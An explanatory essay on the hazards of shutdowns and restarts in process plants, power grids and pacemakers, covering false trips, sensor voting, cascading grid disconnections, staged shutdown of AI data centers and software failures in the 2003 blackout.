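A stalled robotaxi does harm mostly by blocking the road. A tripped process plant can do harm because it is still full of hot, pressurized material that was flowing a few seconds earlier.

When liquid in a pipe stops suddenly, its pressure jumps. If a valve closes fast enough, the jump is

Δp = ρcv,

where ρ is the liquid's density, c is the speed of a pressure wave in the pipe and v is the speed of the flow. For water moving at 2 meters per second in a steel pipe, c is about 1,200 meters per second and the jump is about 24 bar. A pipe that normally runs at 20 bar would briefly have to withstand 44. Closing the valve more slowly reduces the surge, but it also lets more liquid through in a real emergency.

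Cooling during a shutdown strains a plant's metal parts. If a steel part cools by 100°C while the parts around it keep it from shrinking, the stress in it rises by about 240 megapascals, which is close to the stress at which ordinary structural steel deforms permanently. A single shutdown rarely breaks anything, but repeated shutdowns can make cracks grow.

When the plant can no longer process gas, operators often send it to a flare, a tall stack that burns it off. This is much safer than releasing the gas unburned, though the neighbors may get smoke and noise.

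Heat can build up in a vessel that everyone believes is idle. In 2002, workers at First Chemical's plant in Pascagoula, Mississippi, shut down a distillation column and left 1,200 gallons of a raw material for dyes inside. Steam leaking through closed valves kept heating the material. Five weeks after the shutdown, the column exploded and injured three people, according to a digest by the US Chemical Safety Board (CSB).

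Other materials solidify when they stop moving. *Risk of Chemical Accidents During Process Startup* (2021), an alert from the US Environmental Protection Agency, describes an accident at a DuPont insecticide plant in La Porte, Texas. The plant shut down on November 10, 2014, and a solid plug formed in a pipe that carried methyl mercaptan, a toxic chemical. Workers spent several days finding the plug. They then warmed the pipe with hot water and opened valves to a vent line to relieve the pressure. As the plug dissolved, methyl mercaptan flowed through the vent line into a building, and four workers died.

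### How dangerous restarts are

During a restart, operators do by hand much of what automatic controls do in normal operation, and follow procedures they seldom use. The plant may also be in a different state than they expect. In 2013, operators at the Williams plant in Geismar, Louisiana, brought a spare heat exchanger into service without knowing that it contained liquid hydrocarbons. Hot water heated the trapped liquid until the exchanger burst, killing two people and injuring 167.

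The best-known plant startup accident happened at BP's Texas City refinery in March 2005. Operators overfilled a distillation tower while restarting it after maintenance, and the escaping liquid formed a vapor cloud that exploded. The explosion killed 15 people and injured 180, according to the refining magazine PTQ's *Q3 2026 Issue* (2026).

The Center for Chemical Process Safety (CCPS), an industry-sponsored body, wrote in a 1995 book that incidents occur five times more often during startup than during normal operation. The CSB traces this figure to a 1992 list from the insurance broker Marsh McLennan, which covered only large property losses.

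The phrase "five times more often" is also ambiguous. If accidents are five times as frequent per hour during startup, and a plant spends 2% of its time starting up, startups account for about 9% of accidents. If five accidents happen during startup for every one in normal operation, startups account for 83%. The CSB digest seems to use the second meaning, since it credits CCPS with finding that most incidents happen during startup. A later CCPS count fits the first meaning better. According to *Startup Hazards* (2005), only three of the 38 major incidents the CSB had investigated since 1998, or 8%, happened during the startup of continuous equipment. Those three killed 22 people and injured more than 170. The count leaves out startups of batch processes and maintenance after power failures, which also led to serious incidents.

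Another popular figure comes from *Tame Your Transient Operations*, a 2010 article in Chemical Processing by two ExxonMobil engineers. The article says that a typical plant spends less than 10% of its time in "transient operations", such as startups and shutdowns, but has more than half of its process safety incidents then. This would make incidents at least nine times as frequent per hour as during normal running. LNS Research's *Why 10% of Your Operations Cause 50% of Your Safety Incidents* traces the figure to a 1998 study of 500 incidents. But the 2010 article's definition of transient operations includes emergency responses and leaks of hazardous material, so some incidents count as transient only because something had already gone wrong. Half is therefore too high an estimate of the share that startups and shutdowns cause. *Performing HAZOP of Startup/Shutdown Procedures*, a 2013 conference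 abstract, puts that share at about 65% and gives no basis for it.

Calculating the risk of a single restart also requires knowing how many restarts go well. An expert quoted in Chemical Processing's *What Is the Best Way to Manage Transient Operations* knew of nobody who collects general statistics on shutdowns or startups. Restarts are very probably more dangerous per hour than steady running, but the evidence is too weak to say how many times more dangerous.

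### How sensors vote

A plant can reduce false trips by having several sensors vote. In a one-out-of-two arrangement, either sensor can trip the plant. A two-out-of-two arrangement requires a trip signal from both sensors, and a two-out-of-three arrangement requires one from any two of the three.

To compare them, suppose each sensor has dangerous failures at a rate d of 0.02 a year. These leave it unable to detect the hazard and stay hidden until the next test. It also has spurious failures, in which it signals a danger that isn't there, at a rate s of 0.05 a year. Staff test the sensors once a year (T = 1 year), notice spurious failures at once and repair them within 24 hours (R = 0.00274 years).

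A dangerous sensor failure goes unnoticed for half a year on average, so a single sensor is out of action for dT/2 of the time, where d is the rate of dangerous failures and T is the year between tests. This is also its average chance of failing when the plant needs it. A one-out-of-two system loses protection only while both sensors have failed. The chance of this at time t after a test is about (dt)², which averages (dT)²/3 over the year. A two-out-of-two system loses protection if either sensor fails, so its chance is dT, twice that of a single sensor. A two-out-of-three system loses protection if any two sensors have failed. There are three such pairs, so the chance is three times that of one-out-of-two, or (dT)².

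A single sensor causes s false trips a year, and a one-out-of-two pair causes 2s. A two-out-of-two pair trips falsely only if one sensor fails and the other fails during the repair. Either sensor can fail first, so the rate is 2s²R, where R is the repair time in years. With two-out-of-three, any of the three sensors can fail first and either of the other two can fail during the repair, so the rate is 6s²R.

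These formulas treat the sensors as independent, but a single cause can disable several at once, such as a technician miscalibrating all three. If 5% of failures have a common cause, the independent rates fall to 0.95d and 0.95s. The formulas for the redundant arrangements also gain a term, which is 0.05dT/2 for failing on demand and 0.05s for false trips.

| Arrangement | Chance of failing on demand | False trips | Chance of failing, 5% common cause | False trips, 5% common cause |
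|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-out-of-one | 1 in 100 | One in 20 years | 1 in 100 | One in 20 years |
| One-out-of-two | 1 in 7,500 | One in 10 years | 1 in 1,600 | One in 10 years |
| Two-out-of-two | 1 in 50 | One in 73,000 years | 1 in 50 | One in 400 years |
| Two-out-of-three | 1 in 2,500 | One in 24,000 years | 1 in 1,200 | One in 390 years |

If sensors fail independently, two-out-of-three voting seems to nearly eliminate false trips. If 5% of sensor failures have a common cause, false trips become about 60 times as frequent, and almost all of them come from shared faults. A fourth identical sensor would therefore barely help, but using a different type of sensor, or having different people calibrate the sensors, might help a lot. The common-cause share may also differ between dangerous and spurious failures, since their causes are often different.

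These are Ye's formulas, and Lundteigen and Rausand give the same formulas for spurious failures in the two-out-of-two and two-out-of-three arrangements. IEC 61511, the process industry's standard, requires designers to specify a maximum spurious trip rate for each safety function but gives no formula for calculating the rate. For failures on demand, The 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations and use of IEC 61508-6* (2024) sets out longer formulas from IEC 61508 that include repair time. With these numbers, the longer formulas change the results by only about 1%.

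The repair assumption matters much more for false trips. If one sensor in a two-out-of-three system is already signaling danger, the system trips as soon as either of the others does too. Formulas in PTQ's *Q2 2024 Issue* (2024) use the time between tests in place of a short repair time. With yearly tests, they give one false trip in 150 years from independent failures alone, compared with one in 24,000 years when staff fix the sensor within a day.

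Voting between sensors also doesn't prevent false trips caused by the valves. In Ye's pipeline, either valve can stop the flow, so a fault that closes either one causes a false trip. If each valve closed spuriously 0.05 times a year, the pair would cause a false trip every ten years, about 40 times as often as the three sensors.

### Torrance, February 2015

The explosion at ExxonMobil's refinery in Torrance, California, followed a justified trip into a standby mode that was much less safe than it seemed. CSB's *ExxonMobil Torrance Refinery Electrostatic Precipitator Explosion* (2017) describes how it happened.

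The accident began in a fluid catalytic cracker, a unit that turns heavy oil into gasoline. In the reactor, hot powdered catalyst breaks up the oil and gets coated with carbon. The powder flows through a valve into a regenerator, where air burns the carbon off, and then returns to the reactor. The unit has a hydrocarbon side and an air side, which must stay separate because a mixture of the two can explode.

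At 12:50pm on February 16, 2015, vibration in a turbine on the air side reached its limit, and the control system moved the unit into a standby mode that ExxonMobil called "Safe Park". The oil feed and the main air blower stopped, the valves between the two sides closed, and steam flowed into the reactor. But hydrocarbons kept circulating in the main column, the tower that separates the products. The electrostatic precipitator, which removes dust from the exhaust gas with charged plates that give off sparks, also stayed on to comply with pollution rules.

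Two barriers were supposed to keep hydrocarbons away from the sparks. Catalyst would pile up on the closed valve below the reactor and seal it, and steam would keep the reactor at a higher pressure than the main column so that vapor could not flow backward. The catalyst seal failed within minutes. Over six years, the abrasive powder had worn away about 16 square inches of the valve, and the catalyst drained through the gap. ExxonMobil had assumed four to five years between overhauls when it estimated wear. Its routine test moved the valve partway but did not check whether the valve could seal.

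Operators tried four times to restart the turbine. When the attempts failed, managers decided to open it for inspection while the unit was still in Safe Park. They reused a special procedure from a similar job in 2012. The procedure set a minimum steam flow of 2,000 pounds an hour, but nobody had done an analysis to support that number. One operator asked, "Shouldn't it be a lot higher than that?", and a supervisor replied that the engineers had looked at it.

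On the morning of February 18, steam was leaking through the worn valve and escaping from a joint that workers had opened near the turbine. To let the workers reach the joint safely, operators reduced the main steam flow from about 20,000 pounds an hour to 7,500 by 7:16am. This was well above the written minimum, and a slightly lower flow had been enough in 2012. But the catalyst seal had held then, and the pressure in the main column had been about half as high. This time, a leaking heat exchanger had raised the pressure, and hydrocarbons flowed backward through the reactor and the worn valve into the air side.

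A supervisor's personal gas alarm sounded at 8:07am, but work continued. At about 8:40am several more alarms sounded and operators began to evacuate the unit. They raised the steam flow to 35,000 pounds an hour, but this was too late to push back the vapor that had already escaped. The vapor exploded in the precipitator at 8:48am.

The refinery used carbon monoxide detectors to warn of flammable gas. Engineers had assumed that any escaping hydrocarbons would partly burn in the hot regenerator and produce carbon monoxide, but in Safe Park the regenerator was too cool for this. ExxonMobil had also not considered what would happen if the valve or the heat exchanger failed in Safe Park, so its reviews of them recorded only a financial consequence. The company had procedures for entering and leaving Safe Park but none for operating safely in it.

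Four contractors were injured while fleeing and needed first aid. The explosion could have been far worse, because a large piece of debris landed within a few feet of tanks of highly toxic hydrofluoric acid. The refinery ran at limited capacity for more than a year, which cost California motorists an estimated $2.4 billion, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *CSB issues final report on 2015 FCC unit blast at ExxonMobil refinery*.

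ExxonMobil could have shut the unit down completely once staff knew that the valve was leaking. It preferred Safe Park because restarting from there is faster and because it believed that a shutdown could expose workers to greater hazards. The second reason is reasonable, given the hazards of past shutdowns and restarts, but ExxonMobil never compared that risk with the risk of relying on steam alone.

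The refinery's new owner has since written a Safe Park procedure and changed the controls so that the precipitator switches off when the main air blower stops, according to CSB's *Status Change Summary*. In 2015, the blower stopped 44 hours before the explosion. A precipitator can still contain ignition sources for hours after it is switched off, but they would probably have been gone by the time of the explosion. The CSB also notes that some refineries have a second valve that closes only in standby, so it does not wear out in normal use.

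### Why operators bypass protection

Ye warns that frequent false trips undermine operators' trust in a safety function and may lead them to bypass it, temporarily or permanently. This is an engineer's judgment, not a measured effect, but arithmetic makes it plausible. Suppose a plant has 100 safety functions with one sensor each, and each function is needed for a real danger once a century. At the failure rates above, the plant has five false trips a year and about one real one, so an operator who assumes a trip is false will usually be right.

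Even short bypasses make good protection much less reliable. Counting common-cause failures, a one-out-of-two pair of sensors fails once in 1,600 demands. If operators bypass the pair for 1% of the year, or less than four days, it fails about once in 94 demands, which is slightly worse than a single sensor that nobody bypasses.

Bypasses also tend to happen at the most dangerous times. A trip for low flow can prevent a pump from starting, because the flow is zero until the pump runs, so operators may have to disable it briefly. After two failed restarts, they may be tempted to disable more trips. The CSB digest advises against bypassing critical safety devices while troubleshooting a startup or shutdown. AIChE's *Be Smart* (2020), guidance for plants reopening after the pandemic shutdowns, lists bypassed alarms among the things to check before restarting.

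Banning all bypasses would be impractical because staff need to test and repair sensors. Voting makes testing and repair easier, because staff can take one of three sensors out of service while the other two still protect the plant. When operators need a full bypass, it should expire automatically so that nobody has to remember to remove it.

### When false trips are worth accepting

Even so, a protective system that sometimes trips falsely is usually far better than none. Suppose a dangerous overpressure occurs once in ten years and causes an explosion unless the system trips. Over 1,000 years, a single sensor would prevent 99 of 100 explosions and cause 50 false trips. It would prevent about two explosions for every false trip, so it is clearly worth having under the earlier rule of weighing the harm of stopping against the harm of continuing.

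The choice between voting arrangements is closer. When common-cause failures are included, replacing two-out-of-two with one-out-of-two adds about 50 false trips for every explosion it prevents. The change is worthwhile if an explosion is more than about 50 times as harmful as a false trip, which is likely if the explosion could kill people.

Replacing two-out-of-three with one-out-of-two adds about 4,000 false trips for every explosion it prevents. If more than one in 4,000 of these shutdowns and restarts led to an equally bad accident, the more sensitive arrangement would make the plant more dangerous overall, even ignoring lost production. Nobody has the data to say whether the risk is that high, but it could be for a large refinery unit. This helps explain why two-out-of-three is common in the process industry. The third sensor costs money and needs maintenance, but it avoids nearly all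 the false trips that a one-out-of-two pair would cause, and the restarts that follow them.

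## Automatic disconnections and software failures on power grids

A false trip at a refinery mostly endangers the refinery, but when a machine on a power grid disconnects to protect itself, it changes the conditions for every machine still connected, and some of those may then disconnect too.

### Why supply and demand must match

Power lines store almost no electricity, so generators have to produce power at the moment people use it. If demand exceeds supply, the energy of the spinning generators makes up the difference, and they slow down. If supply exceeds demand, they speed up. The grid's frequency follows their speed, and operators try to hold it at 60 Hz in North America and 50 Hz in Europe.

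Let E be the energy stored in the spinning machines, f the frequency and ΔP the surplus of supply over demand. Until something responds, the frequency changes at the rate

df/dt = fΔP/(2E).

Suppose a 60 Hz grid has 120,000 megajoules of stored energy, about four seconds' worth of output at 30,000 MW. If it loses 1,200 MW of generation, the frequency starts falling by 0.3 Hz a second and would reach 57 Hz in about ten seconds if other generators didn't respond, which they do within seconds. Operators keep enough generation in reserve to cover the largest single failure they plan for, but many small units that disconnect together can exceed that. If the frequency falls too far, automatic equipment cuts off some customers to keep the power on for the rest.

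Voltage has to stay within limits too, and it varies from place to place. Operators control it with reactive power, a back-and-forth flow of energy that does no useful work. Supplying reactive power raises the voltage, and absorbing it lowers the voltage. Lightly loaded high-voltage lines supply reactive power, so voltage tends to rise when they carry less power.

### The Blue Cut fire

At 11:45am on August 16, 2016, the Blue Cut wildfire in southern California caused a short circuit between two wires of a 500-kilovolt transmission line. Protective equipment cleared the fault in 42 milliseconds, as it should. The fault had not cut off any solar plants, but solar plants across the region still lost 1,178 MW of output. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes and enforces the continent's grid reliability standards, explains why in its *1,200 MW Fault Induced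 Solar Photovoltaic Resource Interruption Disturbance Report* (2017).

The grid lost about 700 MW of solar generation because inverters, the devices that turn the panels' direct current into alternating current, misread the grid's frequency. They calculated that it had dropped below 57 Hz and tripped, but the real frequency never fell below 59.867 Hz.

An inverter estimates frequency from how quickly the voltage wave advances, and a short circuit can shift that wave abruptly. If the wave slips back by 11 degrees, or about 3% of a cycle, an inverter that measures over 10 milliseconds would get a frequency about 3 Hz too low, while one that measures over 100 milliseconds would be off by only 0.3 Hz. The inverters in the fire had a trip delay of 10 milliseconds.

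Another 450 MW or so stopped because the voltage fell below 90% of normal. Many inverters pause at that point by design, and the ones that paused took about two minutes to return to full output. The tripped inverters had to wait about five minutes before restarting. The grid's frequency recovered in about seven minutes.

The remedy is ride-through, the ability of equipment to stay connected during a brief disturbance. The manufacturer of the inverters that misread the frequency agreed to make them wait five seconds before tripping for low frequency. The delay weakens protection only slightly, because the frequency of a whole grid rarely falls as fast as the false reading did. NERC also found that some manufacturers thought its standard required inverters to trip instantly at 57 Hz, when it only allowed them to.

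Ride-through was harder to add to some older equipment. One manufacturer said 40% of its installed inverters would need major changes or replacement to keep supplying current at low voltage. The problem persisted for years. WECC's *Inverter Based Resource Disturbances in the Western Interconnection* reports that another normally cleared fault led to the loss of 1,046 MW of solar and wind power on March 25, 2024. In July 2025, US federal regulators approved a mandatory ride-through standard for large solar, wind and battery plants.

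### The Iberian blackout of April 28, 2025

In Spain and Portugal, disconnections spread until the whole grid collapsed. More than 50 million people lost power, some for as long as 16 hours. ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, set up an expert panel to investigate. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), a briefing on the panel's findings, describes the event as the first European blackout caused by overvoltage.

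Two episodes of oscillation, in which power and voltage swung back and forth, disturbed the grid in the half hour before the collapse. Operators damped them partly by reducing exports to France and reconnecting lines inside Spain, but these measures left the lines more lightly loaded, which raised the voltage. The voltage on the 400-kilovolt network was still below 420 kV at 12:32pm. The table draws mainly on POWER Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*.

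| Time | Event | Power lost |
|---|---|---|
| From 12:32:00pm | Large renewable plants reduce output and voltage rises | About 500 MW |
| From 12:32:00pm | Small wind and solar units reduce output or disconnect | 208 MW |
| 12:32:57pm | A transformer near Granada trips, cutting off wind and solar plants | 355 MW |
| 12:33:16pm | Solar plants near Badajoz disconnect | 727 MW |
| 12:33:17 to 12:33:18pm | Wind and solar plants disconnect in Segovia, Huelva, Badajoz, Seville and Cáceres | 928 MW |
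| 12:33:19pm | Spain and Portugal begin to fall out of step with the rest of Europe | Not given |
| 12:33:21pm | The alternating-current lines to France trip | Not given |
| 12:33:24pm | The direct-current link to France stops and the Iberian grid collapses | All remaining supply |

The three large trips removed 2,010 MW in 21 seconds. The net load on local networks had also risen by about 317 MW, partly because rooftop solar systems had shut off. ECO News' *Without blaming anyone for the blackout, experts recommend improving monitoring* reported that Klaus Kaschnitz, who co-led the panel, put the point of no return at 12:33:18pm. Spain eventually lost 25,638 MW of load and Portugal 5,900 MW, according to Digital Substation.

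Each trip raised the voltage because many of the plants had been absorbing reactive power. Spanish rules required renewable plants to absorb it in a fixed proportion to their output, whatever the voltage. A plant that absorbed 20 units at full output would absorb 10 at half output and none after a trip. The higher voltage then caused more plants to trip.

Suppose each round of disconnections causes another round r times as large. If r is less than 1, the rounds shrink and the total loss is L/(1 − r), where L is the first loss. If r is 1 or more, the rounds don't shrink, and nothing in the process stops them. The three Iberian losses grew from 355 to 727 to 928 MW, which looks like r was above 1, though the earlier disconnections may not have caused all of the later ones.

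Automatic systems cut off customers as designed, but they were built to handle a shortage of generation. Cutting demand corrects a falling frequency, but it also reduces the load on the lines, which can raise the voltage. In the panel's simulations, more spinning machinery would not have kept Iberia synchronized with the rest of Europe, but larger reserves of reactive power could have prevented the cascade.

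### Which Iberian trips came too early

Spanish rules required generators to stay connected up to 435 or 440 kV, depending on when they entered service. Modern Power Systems' *Six months after the Iberian blackout* reported that the first transformer tripped on overvoltage protection when its 400 kV side was at only 417.9 kV. By that standard, it tripped much too early. The voltage may have been higher on the plants' side, but that would still suggest poor local voltage control, which the panel found in some of these networks.

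It is harder to say which of the later trips were premature. T&D World's *The Iberian Outage* reports that at least 10 disconnections did not comply with the requirements, but that the panel could not establish the cause of most of the early trips. Some plants had overvoltage limits below the legal ones, and some tripped instantly instead of waiting for a spike to pass. Plants were allowed to disconnect when the voltage exceeded their required limit. The voltage in Spain later exceeded 110% of normal, or 440 kV on this network, for a total of 16 seconds, according to a passage of the final report reproduced in the blog post *Informe final sobre el apagón* (2026).

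The Spanish grid operator, Red Eléctrica (2025), called for a review of protection settings to prevent "incorrect" disconnections. The settings were a real problem, but the operator had an interest in drawing attention to them. Spain also allowed its 400-kilovolt grid to reach 435 kV at times, compared with 420 kV elsewhere in Europe, so a plant with legal settings could disconnect at a voltage the grid was allowed to reach. Red Eléctrica's staff switched the shunt reactors (devices that absorb reactive power) by hand, and only about 58% of the reactors' capacity was connected at 12:32pm.

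Correct protection settings would probably have delayed the cascade, and even a short delay could have helped if the reactors had switched automatically. The first two large trips were 19 seconds apart, which is plenty of time for automatic switching but very little for an operator to decide what to do. The panel recommended automatic reactor switching, the 420 kV limit for Spain and a check of protection settings after every unexpected trip.

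### Data centers that leave the grid together

Large electricity users can also upset the balance by disconnecting. On July 10, 2024, a failed lightning arrester caused a fault on a 230-kilovolt line in Virginia. Automatic equipment tried repeatedly to reconnect the line, which produced six faults in 82 seconds. Each lasted between 42 and 66 milliseconds, and the voltage nearby fell to between 25% and 40% of normal. Data centers drawing about 1,500 MW disconnected from the grid, according to NERC's *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions*.

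The data centers' own controls, not utility equipment, disconnected them from the grid and moved them to backup power. Many sites have batteries that take over during a voltage dip and return the load to the grid within moments. Others use a flywheel and a diesel engine, and staff usually have to switch these sites back to the grid by hand. Controls at some sites also count voltage dips. They typically move the site to backup power after three dips in a minute and keep it there until someone intervenes.

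About 1,260 MW of load disconnected at the third dip, 16 seconds after the first, and stayed off the grid for hours. The utility's reconnection attempts and the data centers' counters were each reasonable alone, but nobody had coordinated them. The frequency rose to 60.047 Hz and the voltage to 107% of normal. Operators brought the voltage down by switching off capacitor banks, which supply reactive power.

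A data center's owner has good reason to set its controls this way. In POWER Magazine's *3 GW Off PJM, Again*, Shalin Savalia, an engineer at Amazon Web Services, explains that switching to battery power costs the owner nothing, while losing power to a rack of servers is very expensive. In section one's terms, a stop does the owner almost no harm, so even a slight suspicion is enough to trigger one. Companies then copied their designs from site to site, which made their sites likely to disconnect from the grid together.

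A larger event followed on July 22, 2026. At 7:56am, a wire pulled loose from its fitting on another Virginia line, apparently because badly tightened bolts had made the fitting overheat. *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event* (Wharton, 2026) presents preliminary findings from the utility Dominion and from PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 eastern and midwestern states. About 2,970 MW of data centers disconnected from the grid within half a minute. This raised the voltage, and a little over a minute later another 1,099 MW disconnected in response. PJM puts the overall loss at about 3,800 MW, the largest it has experienced.

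The second wave was 37% as large as the first. If that ratio had continued, the total would have approached 4,700 MW. The total stayed lower partly because several capacitor banks automatically disconnected at high voltage, which removed a source of reactive power. PJM corrected the imbalance in nine minutes, well within the 30 the rules allow, and the data centers returned within half an hour.

### Ride-through rules for data centers

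Texas's ride-through requirements for large electronic loads took effect on August 1, 2026. Experience there suggests that better settings help large loads stay connected during faults. Utility Dive reported that an industrial site on the Gulf Coast repeatedly dropped 400 to 700 MW after nearby faults between 2020 and 2023, and that changes to its motor drives and controls improved its ride-through.

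National rules are taking longer. NERC's first standards for data centers passed their final industry ballot in October 2026. They would cover sites of at least 50 MW connected at 100 kilovolts or more, according to *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption* (Walton, 2026). NERC submitted its proposals to federal regulators in November, according to *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements* (Patel, 2026). This first phase deals with connection requirements and the data planners need. NERC expects to set minimum ride-through requirements in 2027.

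PJM did not wait for them. On November 16 it asked federal regulators to approve its own rules from January 16, 2027, with a year for existing sites to comply, as PJM Inside Lines' *PJM Proposes New Rules to Protect Grid Reliability* (2026) announced. PJM's *Draft of Ride Through Tariff and Manual Revisions for Large Computational Loads* (2026), from September, gives these minimum times, which may have changed before the filing:

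| Voltage as a share of normal | How long a site must ride through |
|---|---|
| Above 120% | No requirement |
| Above 110%, up to 120% | 1 second |
| 90% to 110% | Indefinitely |
| 80% to just under 90% | 2 seconds |
| 50% to just under 80% | 0.5 seconds |
| Below 50% | 0.25 seconds |

A site may reduce its consumption during a deep voltage dip but must return to at least 90% of its earlier level within two seconds of the voltage recovering. The draft also bans schemes that disconnect a site based only on the number of dips. If a site's equipment requires such a scheme, the site must withstand at least six dips in 90 seconds.

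These limits would have covered both the July 2024 faults, six in 82 seconds that each lasted no more than 0.066 seconds, and the July 22, 2026 faults, which cleared in two or three cycles, or at most 0.05 seconds. The draft might have allowed the second wave of disconnections, since it requires a site to tolerate voltage above 110% of normal for only one second. But the voltage would not have risen so much if the first wave had stayed connected.

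Savalia notes that ride-through lets disturbances reach further into a building and that some existing equipment cannot do it, but he still thinks the industry should adopt it. That seems right, because a site with batteries can protect its servers for a fraction of a second without disconnecting from the grid for hours.

### Ordering many AI data centers to shut down

If a government or company ever wanted to stop many AI data centers at once, cutting their grid connection would be a poor way to do it. When the data centers disconnected from the grid on July 22, their computers kept running on batteries and generators. Staff would have to stop the computing itself, which would also make power demand fall.

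PJM serves about 10,000 MW of large computing loads and forecasts up to 30,000 MW more by 2030. In the 2024 and 2026 events, the grid's frequency rose by 0.031 and 0.024 Hz for every 1,000 MW of load lost. At those rates, losing all 10,000 MW at once would raise the frequency to between 60.24 and 60.31 Hz, which generators could probably handle.

Voltage is a greater concern because the sites are concentrated. The two main clusters in northern Virginia can draw up to about 4,250 and 2,190 MW. If both stopped at once while drawing their maximum, the loss would be about 1.7 times as large as on July 22. The resulting overvoltage could disconnect other equipment, possibly including power plants.

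A power grid can handle a large drop in demand much more easily if it is gradual. PJM absorbed 3,800 MW in nine minutes, or about 420 MW a minute. At that pace, 10,000 MW would take 24 minutes. An order that gives data centers half an hour to shut down, on a schedule agreed with the grid operator, should therefore be manageable. Staff could stop the most dangerous systems immediately and the others in stages.

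If every computer had to stop within seconds, sites could keep drawing power for a while through load banks, the large heaters that data centers use to test generators. Few sites are likely to have enough load banks permanently connected to replace their whole load, so planners would need to arrange this in advance. They would also need to schedule the restart, because NERC warns that large loads returning without a schedule can upset the grid's balance again.

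### The software failures of August 2003

Software that only advises operators can do harm if it stops and they don't notice. A clear case is the blackout of August 14, 2003, which cut power to about 50 million people in the northeastern United States and Ontario. The US-Canada Power System Outage Task Force described the blackout in its 2004 final report.

The Midwest's regional grid coordinator, MISO, used a program called a state estimator. Measurements from a grid are incomplete and slightly inconsistent, so the program calculates the voltages and power flows that fit them best. Other software uses the result to test what would happen if each line or generator failed. Soon after noon, the state estimator stopped giving usable results because it had the wrong status for one line. An analyst switched off its automatic five-minute runs to fix the problem, then forgot to switch them back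 on and went to lunch. Staff noticed at about 2:40pm, but a second line with the wrong status caused more trouble. The program was not fully back in service until 4:04pm.

The alarm software at FirstEnergy, a utility in Ohio, failed at 2:14pm. The software's supplier later traced the failure to a programming error that appeared when two processes tried to use the same data at once. The operators' screens showed no new alarms, just as they would if nothing were wrong. Technical staff restarted a failed server at about 3:08pm but did not check with the operators that the alarms were working.

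Three of FirstEnergy's major lines sagged into trees and tripped between 3:05pm and 3:42pm. Neighboring operators called to report signs of trouble, but FirstEnergy's staff had no alarms to confirm the reports and were slow to believe them. A fourth major line tripped at about 4:06pm, two minutes after the state estimator started working again, and the cascade ended within seven minutes of that trip. The Task Force found that disconnecting about 1,500 MW of customer demand around Cleveland and Akron before the fourth line tripped could have prevented the wider blackout.

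The alarm system had failed almost two hours before the cascade began, so the operators lost most of their chance to act. The software failures did not trip any lines. Overgrown trees and poor preparation were also to blame, and the operators might have hesitated to cut off customers even with working alarms.

NERC's standards now require a separate monitor that alerts operators when their alarm software has failed. Transmission operators must also have the state of the grid assessed at least every 30 minutes. If their own software is down, they can use another organization's assessment or do the assessment another way.

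### AI in control rooms

The most established use of AI in control rooms is forecasting. Britain's system operator has used a machine-learning forecast of solar output, based on satellite images, from the nonprofit Open Climate Fix. Such a forecast helps people and conventional scheduling software determine how much generation to have ready, but it does not operate equipment. Other tools handle paperwork. In 2025, California's grid operator planned to test generative AI for analyzing reports of equipment outages. Researchers have also trained AI agents to run simulated grids, but this is still far from giving them control of a real one.

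When an AI forecast is unavailable, operators can keep the power on by using a simpler forecast and holding more generation in reserve, which costs more. Suppose the AI forecast has a typical error of 300 MW, the simpler one has a typical error of 600 MW, and operators hold three times the typical error in reserve. Without the AI forecast, they would need 1,800 MW of reserve instead of 900 MW.

An outdated forecast that still looks current is more dangerous than a missing one. If the solar forecast stops updating at noon and operators still rely on its midday figure at 5pm, they may keep too little generation ready for the evening. The display should show when the forecast last updated and trigger an alarm if it is too old. The alarm should also be monitored, because FirstEnergy's alarm software failed in 2003 without its operators knowing.

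## Medical devices and hospital software that stop

A pacemaker can't respond to a fault by switching itself off, because some patients' hearts barely beat without it. So manufacturers include a backup mode that keeps the heart beating until surgeons can replace the device. In some Boston Scientific pacemakers, the backup mode itself has harmed patients.

### What Safety Mode does

A pacemaker measures the heart's electrical signals through a wire called a lead. Each time it detects a beat, it restarts a timer. If the timer runs out, the pacemaker sends a pulse that makes the heart contract. Doctors set the rate, the strength of the pulse and the sensitivity for each patient.

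Boston Scientific's backup, Safety Mode, replaces these settings with fixed ones. It runs on separate, minimal hardware in case the processor, program or memory fails, as Boston Scientific (2026) explains. A pacemaker that resets three times within about 48 hours enters Safety Mode permanently and needs replacing. The design is fail-operational, since pacing continues after the fault, but the fixed settings differ a lot from the usual ones:

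| Setting | Usual starting value | Safety Mode |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum rate | 60 beats a minute | 72.5 beats a minute |
| Pulse | 3.5 volts for 0.4 milliseconds | 5 volts for 1 millisecond |
| Smallest signal that counts as a heartbeat | 2.5 millivolts | 0.25 millivolts |

In Safety Mode, the pacemaker also measures signals between the tip of the lead and its own metal case, which usually sits near the chest muscles. At ten times the usual sensitivity, it can mistake the muscles' electrical signals for heartbeats. At 72.5 beats a minute, the timer runs for 0.83 seconds. If a patient pushes a heavy door and the muscle signals keep restarting the timer before it runs out, the pacemaker sends no pulses. A patient whose heart keeps up an adequate rhythm may not notice, but one who depends on the pacemaker can faint within seconds.

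For some protection, the mode paces at a fixed rate when it detects electrical noise, but muscle signals evidently don't always trigger this. Boston Scientific measures from the case because some patients' leads don't support measuring between two points on the lead. The high sensitivity presumably helps the device detect weak natural beats, since pacing over them can occasionally set off a dangerous rhythm. Because everybody gets the same settings, the designers had to trade some patients' safety against that of others.

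### A backup mode triggered by a routine check

According to Boston Scientific (2024), manufacturing variations left some batteries in these pacemakers with too high a concentration of lithium salts, which raised their internal resistance. When the pacemakers drew extra current for their radio links, the battery voltage dropped and reset processors that were mostly fine. About 70% of the switches to Safety Mode happened while clinic staff were checking the device. The rest happened elsewhere, where a patient who fainted might have had no help nearby.

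Most of these were false stops, because the pacemaker could have kept running its normal program. Boston Scientific's remedy supports this, since its new software turns off the wireless link when the battery's resistance rises too far, and normal pacing continues. In its *Urgent Field Safety Notice* (2025), the company told doctors to expect normal battery life if the device stays out of Safety Mode. The original design counted resets but did not distinguish a broken processor from a battery that couldn't power the radio.

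Leaving Safety Mode is also risky. The electrical tool that surgeons use to cut tissue can suppress pacing, and lifting the case out of the chest interrupts the circuit that carries the pulses. The surgical team has to be ready to pace the heart another way.

### Deaths and injuries

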